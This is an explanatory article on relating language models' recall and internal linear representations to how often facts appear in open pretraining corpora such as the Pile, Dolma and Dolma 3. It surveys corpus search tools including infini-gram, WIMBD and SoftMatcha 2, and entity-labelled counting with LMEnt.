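# Linking a language model's internals to how often content appeared in its training data

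## What are fully open corpora, and what can be linked to them?

A language model learns nearly everything it can do from a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most developers keep this text private, but a few publish it with the finished model. Anyone with enough computing power can then count how often a phrase, a name or a pair of names occurs in it. Researchers compare these counts with the facts the model recalls, the way it represents those facts internally, and the sentences it writes.

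### Training, hidden states and linear representation

During pretraining, a model receives text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the correct token would have received a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this over the whole corpus in large batches. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models trained for about 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens) per step. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and a series of checkpoints shows the same model at successive stages of training.

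The facts in a language model's weights come from its training corpus. If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", text in the corpus made that continuation likely.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers to make its prediction. At each layer, it represents every token by a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state. The largest Pythia model has 36 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,120 numbers. Later layers must get any information they use about the word "France" from vectors like these.

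A model represents something linearly when a simple geometric operation on hidden states is enough to get at it. The operation can be a step in one direction, so that adding a fixed vector changes the language of the output, say, or its tone. It can also be a map from one vector to another. The idea is older than today's models: with the word vectors of 2013, researchers could subtract "France" from "Paris", add "Spain" and land near "Madrid". For a modern model and the relation between countries and capitals, the corresponding claim is

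$$o \approx W s + b$$

where $s$ is the hidden state of the country's name at some middle layer, $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model produces the capital, and the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every country. Such a map is a linear relational embedding (LRE).

It is a little surprising that this ever works, because the layers between $s$ and $o$ are not linear, and it works much better for some relations than for others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results in which an LRE could replace the model's own computation for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations. Both tasks look up one name from another, so something other than the form of the question must explain the difference. An obvious possible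 explanation is how often the names appear in the training text.

### Open weights and open data

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, and inspect or edit its hidden states, but its training text usually stays private. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen as open-weight models whose makers share neither the data nor enough detail to reproduce them. That has changed little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

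A fully open model comes with weights, training data and code. Checkpoints and a record of the training data's order are also very important for counting. With both, a researcher can calculate a fact's exposure at any checkpoint, which is the number of times it had appeared in training by then, including repeats, and follow that fact in one model as its exposure rises. With only the finished model and its training data, the researcher has a single total for each fact and can only compare different facts. Frequency is then hard to isolate, because common facts differ from rare ones in many other ways.

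### The Pile, Dolma and Dolma 3

Most of the research rests on three corpora and the models that go with them.

| Corpus | Models | Tokens processed in pretraining | Checkpoints | Order of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 402 billion | no frequent ones | not available |
| The Pile | Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) | 300 billion | 154 per model | public, the same for every size |
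| Dolma | OLMo (1 and 7 billion) | about 2 trillion | many | batches can be rebuilt |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion) | 5.9 trillion (7B), 5.5 trillion (32B) | all intermediate ones | exact training mix and training code released |

The Pile is the oldest of these corpora. EleutherAI, a research collective, assembled it from 22 sources, including web pages, biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and emails from the company Enron. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) report in *The Pile* that it contains 825 GiB of English text before repetition. They wanted the better sources to have more weight, so one pass over the Pile contains English Wikipedia three times and the biomedical papers twice, which brings the effective size to 1,254 GiB. A sentence that occurs once in Wikipedia therefore reaches the model three times per pass, but a count on the raw files would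 include it only once.

GPT-J was an early model trained on this corpus. EleutherAI used 402 billion tokens to train it. There is no record of its batches, so researchers who study GPT-J have to use counts over the whole corpus.

Pythia was built to fix this. It has models of eight sizes, each in two versions, one trained on the Pile as it stands and one on a copy without near-duplicates. All models of a version were trained on the same text in the same order, and Biderman and colleagues supply a script that reconstructs the content of every batch. They ask researchers to take counts from that script rather than the raw corpus, because the two differ. The Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, but the standard models were trained on only 300 billion, so their training left out about a tenth of the corpus. The deduplicated copy holds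 only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model out of its results because the model's checkpoints may not match the published data order.

Dolma, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is roughly ten times larger than the Pile. Soldaini and colleagues report 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. About four fifths of the tokens come from web pages, and the rest from code, Reddit, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia. They left out Books3, a collection of pirated books that makes up 12% of the Pile by weight, because of the lawsuits around it. Ai2's OLMo models were trained on Dolma, and its tools can rebuild their training batches. Merullo and colleagues used these tools to count names at eight OLMo checkpoints,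 the first after 41 billion tokens and the last after about 2 trillion. For GPT-J, they could only use total counts.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) release Dolma 3 as both a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text and a 5.9-trillion-token training mix drawn from it. They first removed duplicates, cutting the web portion from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then deliberately reintroduced repetition. Documents that scored high on an automatic quality test could enter the mix up to seven times, while low-scoring ones were left out. A page that appears once in the pool may therefore have reached the model seven times or never, so exposure should be counted in the mix.

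Olmo 3 was also trained on more than this mix. After the main run, it was trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), then on 50 billion tokens (for the 7B model) or 100 billion (for the 32B) to accustom it to long documents. The midtraining text includes 3 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers made from Wikipedia. That is tiny next to 5.9 trillion, but a country and its capital are likely to appear together in such text, and a count that covers only pretraining misses it.

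### Newer releases

Several fully open models have appeared since. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents a suite meant to do for current models what Pythia did in 2023. The suite has five model sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints in total. The models were pretrained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on size. Four fifths of their layers are a recurrent type that GPT-J, Pythia and OLMo lack, so earlier findings about hidden states may not carry over.

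Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, describes one of the larger releases, six models of up to 375 billion parameters from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Four of them share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The pipelines behind the release produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, whereas people wrote nearly all of the Pile. The release also shows why announcements of open data are worth checking. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, tried the linked pretraining datasets the day after the September launch and got an access error, and the card for the largest model listed its data as coming later. Xing's November paper lists the pretraining data as released.

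The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* also offers models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with their training data and code. It covers more than a thousand languages, whereas the Pile, Dolma and Dolma 3 are almost entirely English. The Marin project builds its training mixture from 152 open datasets. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains that the team sorts documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then uses about a thousand small training runs to set each group's sampling rate. As with Olmo 3, how often a document appears in training depends on that rate as well as on the source files.

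### One fact, three comparisons

The fact that Paris is the capital of France can be written as a fact triple with a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris).

The simplest comparison is with recall. A researcher gives the model the words "The capital of France is" and checks whether "Paris" is the most probable continuation. The researcher also finds the co-occurrence count, the number of documents or training sequences in which "France" and "Paris" both appear. One fact can't show whether accuracy rises with the count, and France is a poor test case because the two names must appear together an enormous number of times. The comparison needs many facts, some common and some obscure. Merullo and colleagues use 25 relations and 10,488 different subjects and objects.

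For internal representations, researchers test whether the model gets from France to Paris in a simple way. Merullo and colleagues fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to eight examples of a relation, then apply the result to the other subjects. If the map is good, it sends the hidden state of "France" to a vector that the model decodes as "Paris". A stricter test uses the map in reverse to change the hidden state of "France" and checks whether the model now answers "Madrid". Each score describes a whole relation, so the count to compare it with is the average co-occurrence count over all the relation's pairs, including France and Paris. A model can pass the recall test and still fail this one. For example, it may know every star's constellation but have no single map from stars to constellations.

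Another way to examine a model's internals is to use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions without a list of concepts and breaks hidden states down into those directions. A researcher can then test whether one of the directions responds to Paris, and whether concepts that appear often in the training data are more likely to have one.

The third comparison starts from what the model writes. Suppose it produces the sentence "Paris is the capital and most populous city of France." A search index over the corpus can show whether that exact string of tokens occurs there, how often, and in which documents. The count does not include other wordings of the same fact. If the sentence is long and unusual, a match suggests that the model got it from the corpus. A sentence as ordinary as this one may have thousands of matches, and the model need not have got it from any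 of them.

### Why anyone wants the link

Researchers link a model's internals to its training data partly to explain why some internal structures form and others do not. Much research on these internals relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions or other linear structures. As Merullo and colleagues point out, the hypothesis does not explain when or why this happens, and the gap between cities and constellations remains unexplained. Training text is one of the few possible explanations that researchers can measure directly, if they have access to it.

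A second use is to predict, before testing a model, which facts it is likely to fail to recall. This works if recall depends on frequency in a regular way. Developers could also use these predictions to adjust the training data. They already decide how many times to repeat a document, as with the sevenfold repetition in Olmo 3, and Merullo and colleagues suggest adjusting the data so that chosen terms reach a given frequency.

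If the frequency of content in training data measurably affects a model's hidden states, researchers might also be able to use the hidden states of an open-weight model to estimate how often content appeared in its private corpus. Such estimates could help detect cases where the training data contain the test questions, a problem called benchmark contamination that Ettinger and colleagues mention. Contamination can make even spurious rewards look as effective as real ones in later training, and outsiders cannot check for it directly when the data are undisclosed. The method would work only on models that people can download, because a company that offers its model solely through a website or programming interface does not expose the hidden states. Researchers would also need fully open models to test the method, because they can compare estimated frequencies with true ones only when the training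 data are public.

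## How can a corpus of trillions of tokens be searched?

The simplest way to count a phrase is to read the whole corpus. RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per token. Khan (2026), in *Cascade*, measured a solid-state drive that reads 6.7 gigabytes per second, so one pass over RedPajama would take about seven minutes. A program can look for many phrases in the same pass, but every new search needs another pass. Building an index first makes more sense. This takes a day or two of computing, and each lookup afterwards takes a fraction of a second.

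Much of this research uses an index called infini-gram. Liu, Min and colleagues (*Infini-gram*, 2024) built it on the suffix array, a data structure from 1990 that works for phrases of any length.

### How a suffix array counts a phrase

A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. The text "the cat saw the cat sleep" has six tokens and therefore six suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

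| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat saw the cat sleep |
| 2 | 5 | cat sleep |
| 3 | 3 | saw the cat sleep |
| 4 | 6 | sleep |
| 5 | 1 | the cat saw the cat sleep |
| 6 | 4 | the cat sleep |

The suffix array is the middle column: 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4. It does not store the suffixes themselves, because each one can be recovered from the text and its starting position.

Each occurrence of a phrase in the text starts one suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "the cat" have ranks 5 and 6, so the count is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. They start at positions 1 and 4, where the phrase occurs in the text. To show the documents containing the phrase, infini-gram looks up these positions in a list of where each document starts.

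The engine finds the block by binary search, starting in the middle at rank 3. "Saw the cat sleep" comes before "the cat" alphabetically, which rules out ranks 1 to 3. Rank 5 begins with "the cat", so the block starts there or at rank 4. Rank 4 is "sleep", which also comes before "the cat", so the block starts at rank 5. A second search finds its end. Each comparison halves the ranks that remain, so a text of $N$ tokens takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons per search. That is 3 for six tokens and about 40 for a trillion. Khan reports 33 to 38 comparisons on real corpora of 8 to 238 billion tokens.

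The real index sorts by the tokens' numeric codes rather than alphabetically. Any fixed order works, as long as entries that begin with the same tokens end up next to each other.

### Why the index takes seven bytes per token

Infini-gram stores two numbers for each token. One is the token's code, which fits into two bytes because the vocabulary has fewer than 65,536 entries. The other is an entry in the suffix array, which must be able to point to any position in the text. This entry takes five bytes, which can distinguish about 1.1 trillion positions, enough for about 550 billion tokens at two bytes each. The two numbers therefore take seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for RedPajama.

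Larger corpora have to be split into pieces, called shards, also because the text of each shard must fit into the machine's memory during sorting. A query searches all shards at once and adds up the counts. In the same way, a researcher can combine the indexes of two corpora or subtract the index of a part from that of the whole.

The older method was to store a table of all n-grams and their counts. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of the 5-grams in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take 28 terabytes, almost three times the size of the suffix array index, and it couldn't be used to count a six-token phrase. Tables for every length would be far too large, because a text of $N$ tokens contains $N(N+1)/2$ stretches of consecutive tokens. Even the six-token example has 21 of them, 18 of which are distinct, while its suffix array has six numbers. Liu and colleagues estimate that their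 four corpora, which total 5 trillion tokens, contain at least 2 quadrillion distinct n-grams, excluding those that cross document boundaries. At ten bytes each, the table would take 20 petabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for the index.

### Building and querying

Sorting takes the most computation. Liu and colleagues needed about 48 hours for RedPajama on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory. They also indexed Dolma, the Pile (380 billion tokens) and C4, a corpus of cleaned web text (200 billion).

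Khan's program, which does the sorting on a graphics processor, indexed a deduplicated, 238-billion-token version of the Pile in 37 minutes. Infini-gram's own software took 134 minutes on the same server. Across seven corpora, Khan's program was 3.0 to 8.2 times faster.

Khan also points out a shortcut in infini-gram's software. When it merges sorted blocks, it compares only the first 50,000 tokens of two suffixes, so suffixes that match for longer than that can end up in the wrong order. Even the deduplicated Pile contains a repeated stretch of 2.2 million tokens. The shortcut doesn't affect counts of phrases shorter than 50,000 tokens, because two suffixes with the same first 50,000 tokens either both start with the phrase or both don't, regardless of their order. Khan's counts matched infini-gram's in every test, with phrases of up to 1,000 tokens.

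A finished index can stay on disk, and an ordinary computer with eight processor cores can run the queries. Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes 18 to 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand. This is because nearly all the time is spent waiting for the disk, which delivers a few thousand bytes at once even when fewer are needed.

### Queries that combine several phrases

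Suffix arrays are less suited to counting fact triples, which requires counting how often two names occur near each other. The array holds the positions of "France" and "Paris" in separate blocks, each sorted by the words that follow the name. To find where the two names occur near each other, the engine has to fetch positions from both blocks and compare them, which takes longer the more matches there are.

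Infini-gram's public interface therefore restricts such queries. According to its documentation, *API Endpoint*, users can join phrases with AND and OR, but two phrases joined by AND count as co-occurring only if they are at most 100 tokens apart, a limit that users can raise to 1,000. The resulting count of nearby pairs can differ a lot from the number of documents that contain both names, since a long article may mention France at the top and Paris only near the end.

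The second restriction is that if a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines only a random sample of 50,000 and estimates the count from those. "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, so the sample covers about 2% of its occurrences. If the other phrase is equally common and the engine samples it independently, only about one in 2,200 real pairs has both halves in the samples, and two phrases that occur together a thousand times will more often than not get a count of zero. The documentation warns of this problem, with "birds AND oil" as its example. Users can raise the sample to 500,000, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

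This complicates experiments on frequency and recall, because counts are exact for pairs of rare names but may be far off for the most common pairs, such as France and Paris. The interface marks approximate counts, so users can at least exclude them or count those pairs another way.

### The ∞-gram model

Liu and colleagues also turned their index into a language model. A classical n-gram model predicts the next token from the few tokens before it. A 5-gram model, for example, looks up how often the last four tokens occur in the corpus and in what share of those cases a given token follows. Four tokens are often too little to go on, but a fixed longer context usually has no match in the corpus at all. The infinity-gram (∞-gram) model instead uses as much of the preceding text as the corpus contains:

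$$P_\infty(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}\, w_i)}{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

Here $w_i$ is the token to predict, $\mathrm{cnt}$ is the number of occurrences in the corpus, and $n$ is the largest value for which the denominator is above zero.

If the corpus is the six-token example and the prompt is "we think the cat", the sequence "think the cat" has no match. But "the cat" occurs twice, followed once by "saw" and once by "sleep", so each gets a probability of one half. The prompt "saw the cat" occurs in full and is followed only by "sleep", which gets a probability of 1.

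Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram model on text held out from the Pile's training set. They took 50 documents from each of the Pile's sources, cut each document to 1,024 tokens, and used the training set as the corpus. They first removed the 0.6% of training documents that overlapped too much with the test text, since the model could otherwise have copied from the same document. The ∞-gram model gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the longest match was at least 15 tokens long, the ∞-gram model's figure rose above 75%.

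So simple lookup can predict nearly half of ordinary written text, but many of those tokens are easy. The ∞-gram model does well at completing long words, stock phrases and names that have already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr". It is not very good at the first token of a name, which is usually where a fact has to come from. (An appendix mentions that it greatly outperforms Llama 2 70B on tests of factual knowledge, but gives no numbers.)

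Some of its success may also come from leftover overlap between the test text and the corpus. Liu and colleagues mixed its predictions with those of Llama 2 13B and measured how much closer this brought the model to perfect prediction. The mixture closed 23% of the gap on the Pile's test text. On Wikipedia articles written after both reference corpora were complete, the same method closed between 0% and 6%, although a more elaborate mixing method reached 20% on one month's articles.

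### WIMBD: an index of documents

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced WIMBD, a platform that indexes documents instead of positions. It uses the search engine Elasticsearch, which keeps an inverted index. This lists the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. A document that reads "the cat saw the cat sleep" would add 1 to the number of documents with "the cat", whereas a suffix array would count 2 occurrences.

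This tool is a more natural fit for pairs of names. To find the documents with both "France" and "Paris", the engine takes the list of documents containing each name and keeps those on both lists, however far apart the names are in the text.

WIMBD's other half makes full passes over a corpus, splitting the work among many processors, to answer questions that no single search can, such as which 10-grams are most common. In the Pile, the most common 10-gram is a dash repeated ten times. There are far too many distinct 10-grams to keep in memory, so WIMBD assigns each one to a slot in a table of limited size. Different 10-grams can share a slot, so the reported counts are upper bounds.

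Elazar and colleagues also found that over 60% of the Pile's documents are exact duplicates because of its deliberate repeats. Infini-gram's index of the Pile has the same number of documents as theirs (210,607,728), so counts from either tool already include the repeats.

The drawback is the time and money this takes. Elazar and colleagues analysed ten corpora with more than 35 terabytes of text in total. Running their full set of counts on C4 took 47 hours and about $443 of computing. That figure excludes Elasticsearch, which needs a few days to index such a corpus and is expensive to keep running.

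### Infini-gram mini: a compressed index

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, set out to make the index smaller than the text itself. They used the FM-index, a structure popular in genetics, which is easiest to understand from the six-token example. Go down the sorted suffixes and write out the token that comes before each one in the text:

the, the, cat, cat, (start of text), saw

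A search for "the cat" starts with its last word. The suffixes that start with "cat" have ranks 1 and 2, and the first two entries of the list are both "the", so "the cat" occurs twice. To extend the phrase to "saw the cat", the search finds the suffixes that start with those two occurrences of "the". The two entries are the first and second "the" in the list, so their suffixes are the first and second that start with "the", at ranks 5 and 6. The entries at those ranks are "(start of text)" and "saw", so "saw the cat" occurs once.

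The list compresses well because similar contexts tend to follow the same word, so equal entries cluster together. The list and an end marker are enough to reconstruct the entire text, so the index does not need a separate copy. Infini-gram mini stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others when needed. The resulting index is 44% of the size of the text.

Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 terabytes this way, in about 50 days of work for a single machine with 128 processors. The corpora were the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and three monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) extends this to 83 terabytes and reports that the index takes 12 times less storage than the original infini-gram's. The difference is only a factor of 4 to 5 for the Pile and DCLM-baseline,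 which both tools have indexed. Infini-gram, at seven bytes per token, needs about 2.7 and 30 terabytes for them, while infini-gram mini needs 0.6 and 7.5. The factor of 12 makes more sense as a comparison with a suffix array over single characters, which would be much bigger than one over tokens.

Compression makes queries slower. The search moves through the phrase one character at a time, so longer phrases now take longer. Strings of up to 10 characters take at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters takes 8 seconds in one Common Crawl snapshot and 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline.

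Xu and colleagues used the index to look for test questions in web text. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in a corpus. Of 24 well-known benchmarks, 12 had a non-trivial share of dirty questions.

### SoftMatcha 2: near matches

All three tools find only exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that also finds similar phrases. The engine represents each word by a vector and treats words with similar vectors as possible substitutes.

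SoftMatcha 2 builds its candidates word by word, because trying every combination of substitutes would take far too long. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and drops those that do not occur in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", drops the combinations that do not occur, and does the same for "medal". This eliminates most combinations early, because most sequences of words never occur. The engine can also insert or leave out a word, which lowers the similarity only a little for words like "the" and more for informative ones.

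The method needs very fast exact lookups, which SoftMatcha 2 achieves by keeping a thinned-out copy of the sorted index in memory. The copy shows roughly where a phrase is, and a single disk access then finds its exact position. On FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of exact lookups took no more than 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram. For near matches, 95% of searches took no more than 278 milliseconds. The index is 21.6 terabytes, including the text, while infini-gram's is 9.9 terabytes without it.

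An exact search for "Olympics gold medalist" finds 838 occurrences in FineWeb-Edu but misses the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", without the "s". Counting facts with near matches is risky, however. "Olympics silver medalist" has a similarity of 84.8% to the query, higher than the 82.0% for "olympic gold medallist", which differs only in spelling. A program that counted every match above 80% would mix gold medalists with silver ones. SoftMatcha 2 also compares only single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

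Searching for near matches found little additional benchmark contamination. Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338, and soft search flagged another 36, of which they confirmed 29 by hand. Some of these differed from the original by a comma, and others only in their numbers.

| Tool | What it indexes | What a search counts | Size of the index | Time per count | Two names together |
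|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | Positions of tokens | Exact occurrences | 7 bytes per token | About 20 ms (1.4 trillion tokens) | Within 1,000 tokens at most; sampled if frequent |
| WIMBD | Documents | Documents with an exact match | About 2 times the text, by Xu and colleagues' estimate | Not reported | Anywhere in a document |
| infini-gram mini | Positions of characters, compressed | Exact occurrences | 0.44 times the text | 0.4 to 25 s | Not supported by the public interface |
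| SoftMatcha 2 | Short sequences of words | Exact and similar phrases | About 3 times the text, which is included | Under 0.3 s for 95% of soft searches (1.4 trillion tokens) | Only as parts of one phrase |

### Which corpora the public services cover

Anyone can query infini-gram without building an index. Its documentation lists 13 indexes, some of which cover only samples or test sets. The largest cover the training data of Ai2's Olmo 2 models, with 4.6 trillion tokens each. The index for the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model has 82 million more documents than the index of the pretraining mix because it includes data from later stages of training. Other indexes cover DCLM-baseline, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

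Dolma is available in version 1.7, with 2.6 trillion tokens. According to infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* for June 2024, this version would replace the index of version 1.6, of which only a sample remains. The two versions give different counts, which matters for anyone repeating an older experiment.

Infini-gram mini's service covers more of the web. Its *API Endpoint* lists the seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025, as well as DCLM-baseline and the Pile. The snapshots show what was on the web in those months, not what any particular model was trained on, so a count in them is at best a rough guide to exposure. Each query is a single, case-sensitive string.

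SoftMatcha 2 has an online demo in seven languages, with an English corpus of around 100 billion tokens. Elazar and colleagues released the code for WIMBD, which others can use to index their own corpus.

None of these services lists Dolma 3. OLMoTrace, Ai2's tool for finding word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data, runs on infini-gram, and the software developer Simon Willison has shown it working on an answer from Olmo 3. But it displays matching documents and is not meant for counting. The indexes also don't record the order of training, so counting occurrences up to a given checkpoint requires a tool like Batch Search, which searches the training batches themselves.

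Researchers who need total counts in Dolma 3 can build their own index. An index of its 5.9 trillion tokens would take up about 41 terabytes of disk space. Building it would take one machine a little over eight days at the speed Liu and colleagues reported for RedPajama. At the speed of Khan's program on the Pile, it would take about 15 hours, with the corpus split into some 15 shards.

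## What should count as one appearance in the training data?

Take a short news item: "Buffalo won on Sunday. The Bills had not played in Buffalo since November, and the city celebrated. Someone even brought a buffalo." The first "Buffalo" is an American football team, the second is a city in New York State, and the third is an animal. How often Buffalo appears here depends on the definition:

| Definition | Count | Matches |
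|---|---|---|
| The string "Buffalo", same capitals | 2 | the team, the city |
| The string "buffalo", any capitals | 3 | the team, the city, the animal |
| The string "Buffalo, New York" | 0 | none |
| Documents containing "Buffalo" | 1 | the whole item |
| Mentions of the city | 2 | "Buffalo", "the city" |
| Mentions of the team | 2 | "Buffalo", "The Bills" |

The case-sensitive search happens to give the right number for the city, but one of its two matches refers to the team, and it misses the reference "the city".

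Research on factual knowledge needs to know how often a model met a thing or a fact, and no string count gives quite that.

### Names and their variants

Even a plain string search involves choices. Infini-gram tokenises a query before searching, and "Buffalo" at the start of a line, "Buffalo" after a space and "BUFFALO" in a headline can all be different tokens. So when Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) counted diseases and symptoms in Dolma for *Counting Clues*, they searched for each term in several spacings and capitalisations. A search over characters, like infini-gram mini's, avoids this problem but finds "Niger" inside "Nigeria".

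Searching for a longer name reduces ambiguity but misses more mentions. "Buffalo, New York" almost always means the city, but few writers repeat the full name after the first sentence. Soft matching of the kind Yoneda and colleagues developed finds variants in spelling and wording, but it can't distinguish between different meanings of "Buffalo."

### LMEnt: a corpus with labelled entities

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) instead labels the things that the text refers to. Its corpus is English Wikipedia, which has 3.6 billion tokens, and the team trained 12 models on it. Each label is an identifier from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. For example, the city of Buffalo is Q40435 and the Buffalo Bills football team is Q221626. The models never see the labels, which are used only for searching the corpus afterwards.

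The labels come from three sources. Wikipedia's own hyperlinks supply 115 million mentions. They are the most reliable source because human editors added them, but the site's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article. The entity-linking program ReFinED supplies another 203 million. It compares the words around a name with short descriptions of the candidates and gives each candidate a confidence score. In the article on the quarterback Josh Allen, it links "Buffalo" to the city with a score of 0.98 where the text describes a company based there.

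The third source is coreference resolution, which groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. A program called Maverick puts "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills", "the team" and "their" in one group. Maverick doesn't identify the entity, so Gottesman and colleagues look at the hyperlinks and entity links inside the group. If these all lead to the football team, they give "the team" the same label. This also links "Buffalo" in "his Buffalo tenure" to the team.

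Some groups link to more than one entity. One contains "the hospital" and "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital in Buffalo", and the second phrase has labels for both a hospital and a city. The scoring method compares wording and gives the hospital the higher score, because "the hospital" shares a word with the hospital's name and none with the city's.

Coreference adds 310 million mentions. The three sources overlap a lot, so the total is 400 million, or about one mention for every nine tokens, rather than 628 million. Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors.

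LMEnt also records which training sequence contains each mention and at which step the model processed it. Many training programs join documents end to end and cut the result into equal lengths, but each LMEnt sequence contains text from a single article and never ends in the middle of a mention.

The annotation programs used whole articles to assign labels, but the model processes long articles as several separate training sequences. The article on Josh Allen gives his full name in its first sequence and calls him just "Allen" in the second. The label in the second sequence is correct, but a model reading that sequence alone has much less information about who "Allen" is. Whether the second sequence should count as an appearance of Josh Allen depends on whether we want to count what the text is about or what the model could have worked out from it.

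The method also requires a lot of computation. Entity linking and coreference resolution took five days on eight H100 graphics processors. At that speed, processing the 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 would take about 22 years on the same processors.

### How much string searches get wrong

Gottesman and colleagues tested their labels against string searches for 1,000 entities, some common and some rare. One search looked for an entity's main name with exact capitalization, to approximate infini-gram. The other ignored capitalization, as WIMBD does. They then repeated both searches with the aliases listed in Wikidata. For the city of Buffalo, they added "Buffalo, NY", "The Queen City", "The Nickel City" and "City of Light".

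For each entity and method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each of up to 100 randomly chosen retrieved sequences actually mentioned the entity. The labels produced more correct sequences than the string searches did for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the search.

For 40% of entities of middling frequency, the labels gave at least 20 more correct sequences than string searches did. String searches sometimes found fewer than ten sequences for a very common entity, presumably because hardly anyone uses its official name. They did relatively well on other common entities, but the labels still did better for at least 60% of that group.

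Precision, the share of retrieved sequences that are correct, depended on how many sequences a method retrieved. With the labels it stayed at 97% or above. With the exact main name it fell to 84%. When matching included aliases and ignored capitalization, it fell to 27%, meaning that nearly three of every four matches were about something else. Only names with very many matches can yield the largest numbers of sequences, so these low figures best describe frequent names.

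Searches with aliases did about 40% worse than those without, because the test looked at no more than 100 sequences per entity and false matches took the place of correct ones. Without capitals, "city of light" mostly finds Paris, and "the queen city" is also a nickname of Cincinnati and Charlotte. If the test had looked at every match, aliases couldn't have lost a correct sequence, because a search with aliases also finds everything that the main name finds.

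Aliases may still be worth using to collect passages about Buffalo if someone can filter the passages afterwards. They are riskier for a frequency count, because every false match goes into the total. Counting only the main name gives a total that is too low, but including a long list of aliases can make it several times too high.

These errors would do less harm if they were the same for every entity, because a count that is always half the true number still puts facts in the right order. But "Ouagadougou" almost always means the city, while "Buffalo" has several meanings, so a string search may be nearly right for one city and far off for another. Random errors tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is, and errors that depend on the type of name can also create a false difference between groups. For example, musicians with common names would seem to be mentioned more often than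 they are.

Gottesman and colleagues compared their labels with imitations of infini-gram and WIMBD rather than the tools themselves, and only on Wikipedia, which is far more orderly than most web text. Hyperlinks were the most useful source of labels, and most web pages lack links of this kind, but entity linking alone did nearly as well, so the approach could work elsewhere. Removing coreference made little difference to the test, partly because a judge who reads only "his Mexico City Policy" can't easily tell that "his" means Donald Trump.

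### Documents, training sequences and windows

Counting pairs also requires choosing how close together the two names must be. WIMBD counts pairs within whole documents and infini-gram counts them within windows, but neither unit matches the training sequences that a model processes. If a sequence ends between "Buffalo" and "New York", the model doesn't process the two together.

Merullo and colleagues wrote a program called Batch Search to count pairs of names in the sequences a model is trained on. It goes through OLMo's tokenized training batches in their original order and records every occurrence of about 10,000 names. Two names co-occur if they are in the same training sequence. The search covered about 2 trillion tokens and took roughly a day on 900 processors. The program gives a separate count for every checkpoint. It also stores the exact position of each match, so the same output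 can later be used to count co-occurrences within a smaller window, such as 50 tokens.

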